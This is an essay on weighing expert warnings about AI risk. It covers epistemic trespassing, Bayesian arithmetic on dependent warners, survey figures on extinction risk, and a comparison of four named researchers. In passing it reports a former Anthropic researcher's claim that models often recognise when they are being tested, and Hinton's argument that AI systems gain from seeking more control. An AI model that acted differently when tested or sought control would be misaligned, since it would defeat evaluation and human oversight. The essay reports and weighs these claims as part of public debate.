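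A founder such as Sam Altman can speak with authority about how AI companies make decisions, and can ask his staff what the models do. He has less expertise when he predicts how AI will affect society. Celebrities such as will.i.am do not overstep their expertise in this way when they sign warnings, because they do not claim to be experts in a related field. Their signatures show that they trust certain experts, which gives a listener almost no evidence about the danger.

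Experts can avoid making judgments outside their field by making conditional claims. A machine-learning researcher can say that if companies train a much more capable system with today's methods, nobody will know how to control it, and let others estimate how likely companies are to do so. Experts can also work with people from the other fields. Congress would learn more from a joint report by an AI researcher, a security specialist and an economist than from three separate opinions that each cover all three fields.

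The main objection is that somebody has to decide who the trespassers are. Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* discusses one of Ballantyne's examples, the biologist Richard Dawkins, whose books on religion annoyed philosophers. Dawkins had by then made religion his main subject for at least a decade, so it is unclear why philosophers should be the ones to exclude him. A reasonable reply is that people become experts through evidence and skill, whatever their job title, so outsiders can become insiders. Listeners can often tell whether an outsider has done so, and *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that judges and jurors can often recognise a trespasser from credentials and track record.

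### Five warners or one

People are often reassured or alarmed by the number of experts on one side. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show when that number should count as evidence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 1% chance that a danger is real, or odds of 1 to 99. Five people warn of it, and each would do so with probability 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.2 if it were not, so each warning has a likelihood ratio of 3.

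If the five reached their conclusions independently, the listener multiplies the ratios: 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243. The odds become 243 to 99, a probability of 71%. If four of them are repeating the first, they would have warned whether or not the first was right. Each of the four then has a ratio of 1, which leaves the odds at 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%.

Most real groups are somewhere in between. Suppose each of the four repeats the first warner half of the time and judges independently the other half. After the first warning, each of them will warn with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it is not. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.33, compared with 3 for a fully independent warner.

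| How the other four form their views | Combined likelihood ratio | Belief in the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 243 | 71% |
| Half the time by repeating the first | 9.5 | 9% |
| Always by repeating the first | 3 | 3% |

Even partial copying among warners removes most of the value of having many of them. Dissent also lowers the listener's belief. If four of five independent people warned and the fifth denied the danger, the fifth's ratio would be 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and the listener's belief would be 29%, compared with 71% if all five had warned.

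The people who warn about AI are far from independent of one another. Altman, Musk and Amodei all helped to build OpenAI, where Jacob Coxon also worked before he joined Anthropic. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon told WIRED that Anthropic's staff agree that the next year or two is "crunch time for humanity", and said he was quoting colleagues literally. Evan Hubinger, who confirmed Coxon's account of what AI developers believe, also worked at Anthropic. Their two opinions on whether AI will be catastrophic should therefore carry little more weight than one.

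People who share a background can still think for themselves. Yann LeCun worked in Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory in the 1980s and later with Yoshua Bengio, and he rejects their warnings. His disagreement does not prove that Hinton and Bengio are independent of each other. Goldman shows that a person who follows another only 40% of the time still adds no evidence if that person is equally likely to follow when the other is wrong, so a second warner's agreement matters only if they would have noticed a mistake.

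A second warner adds more support if they had their own evidence or looked for flaws in the first one's reasoning, because they might then have noticed a mistake. Geoffrey Hinton has a fairly good claim to this kind of independence. He said he changed his mind about AI in early 2023 after comparing brains with digital computers, because thousands of copies of a digital model can share whatever each one learns. That reason came from his own work and owed little to the people at OpenAI or Anthropic. His and Yoshua Bengio's warnings together therefore deserve more weight than one warning, though probably less than two fully independent ones.

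### What AI researchers think

A survey reaches people outside these circles. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts questioned researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. 2,778 people responded, about 15% of those contacted. Katja Grace and colleagues published the results in January 2024.

One question asked respondents for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer among 1,321 people was 5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on how the question was worded, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete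 by AI?* (2025). People who say that over half of AI researchers see such a risk are therefore quoting the top of the range.

A 15% response rate leaves room for bias. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer, or people who dismiss the subject may have been. Before a public event at Harvard University, the audience gave a mean probability of 50.5% in answer to a similar question, which suggests how much results depend on who responds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference between the two surveys partly to the audience having chosen to attend, and partly to more than two years of AI progress between them. AI has advanced much further since then, so the 2023 figures are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

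*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a smaller survey of AI experts from February 2025, found that many who were highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. Their opinions on this question are therefore less informed, but also more independent, because they have spent less time among the people who issue the warnings. Safety specialists are better informed but less independent. By Anderson's standard, experts have not reached a consensus either that a catastrophe is likely or that the risk is small enough to ignore.

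### Four people and the same questions

Applying the criteria to Hinton, Amodei, LeCun and Coxon shows how much the criteria can help a listener. Of the four, only LeCun thinks the fear of extinction is mistaken.

| Criterion | Hinton | Amodei | LeCun | Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition by other experts | Turing Award, Nobel Prize | Influential research on language models | Turing Award | Research jobs at two frontier companies |
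| Access to a frontier company's evidence | Until 2023 | Current | None at OpenAI or Anthropic | Until September 2026 |
| Financial interest | Has invested in an AI company | Runs Anthropic and owns shares in it | Runs an AI company | OpenAI shares, which he has promised to give away |
| Prediction that did well | Neural networks would succeed | Larger models would keep improving | Neural networks would succeed | Too early to say |
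| Prediction that did badly | Radiologists would soon be redundant | AI would write 90% of code, if he meant everywhere | Language models could not learn simple physical facts from text | Too early to say |

LeCun made his failed prediction in January 2022, when he said that no language model, however large, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, models were answering such questions correctly. LeCun can say that answering correctly is not understanding, much as Hinton says that he was right about scans and wrong only about radiologists' jobs. A listener who accepts one of these defences ought to consider the other.

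Hinton and LeCun have more recognition than the other two, but they shared the Turing Award, so it doesn't help a non-expert choose between them. The award was also not for work on controlling AI. Financial interest doesn't clearly distinguish the four either, since all of them have had money in AI. LeCun's company is developing an alternative to today's language models, so he gains if people think those models are limited. His benefit from his message is easier to see than Amodei's.

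All four pass Anderson's test of answering objections. LeCun argues that engineers will build safe objectives into AI, and that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. Hinton replies that gaining more control would help a system achieve almost any goal. Both men respond to objections instead of just repeating their claims, though listeners may not be able to tell who is right.

They do differ in their access to evidence, and the differences depend on the claim. Coxon witnessed what his colleagues said and how their models behaved. He said that models' ability to recognise tests came up daily in his work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat*. His youth and lack of prizes hardly affect the credibility of that testimony, though they matter more when he predicts the fate of humanity. Amodei knows more than any of the others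 about Anthropic's newest models, but outsiders can check little of what he reports. Hinton and LeCun rely mainly on general knowledge of how neural networks learn, which changes more slowly than the models do.

Coxon's record will soon be easier to judge, because he told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. He also told CNN that current models pose no extinction risk because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. LeCun would agree. They disagree about systems that nobody has built yet, and none of the four has a record on that subject.
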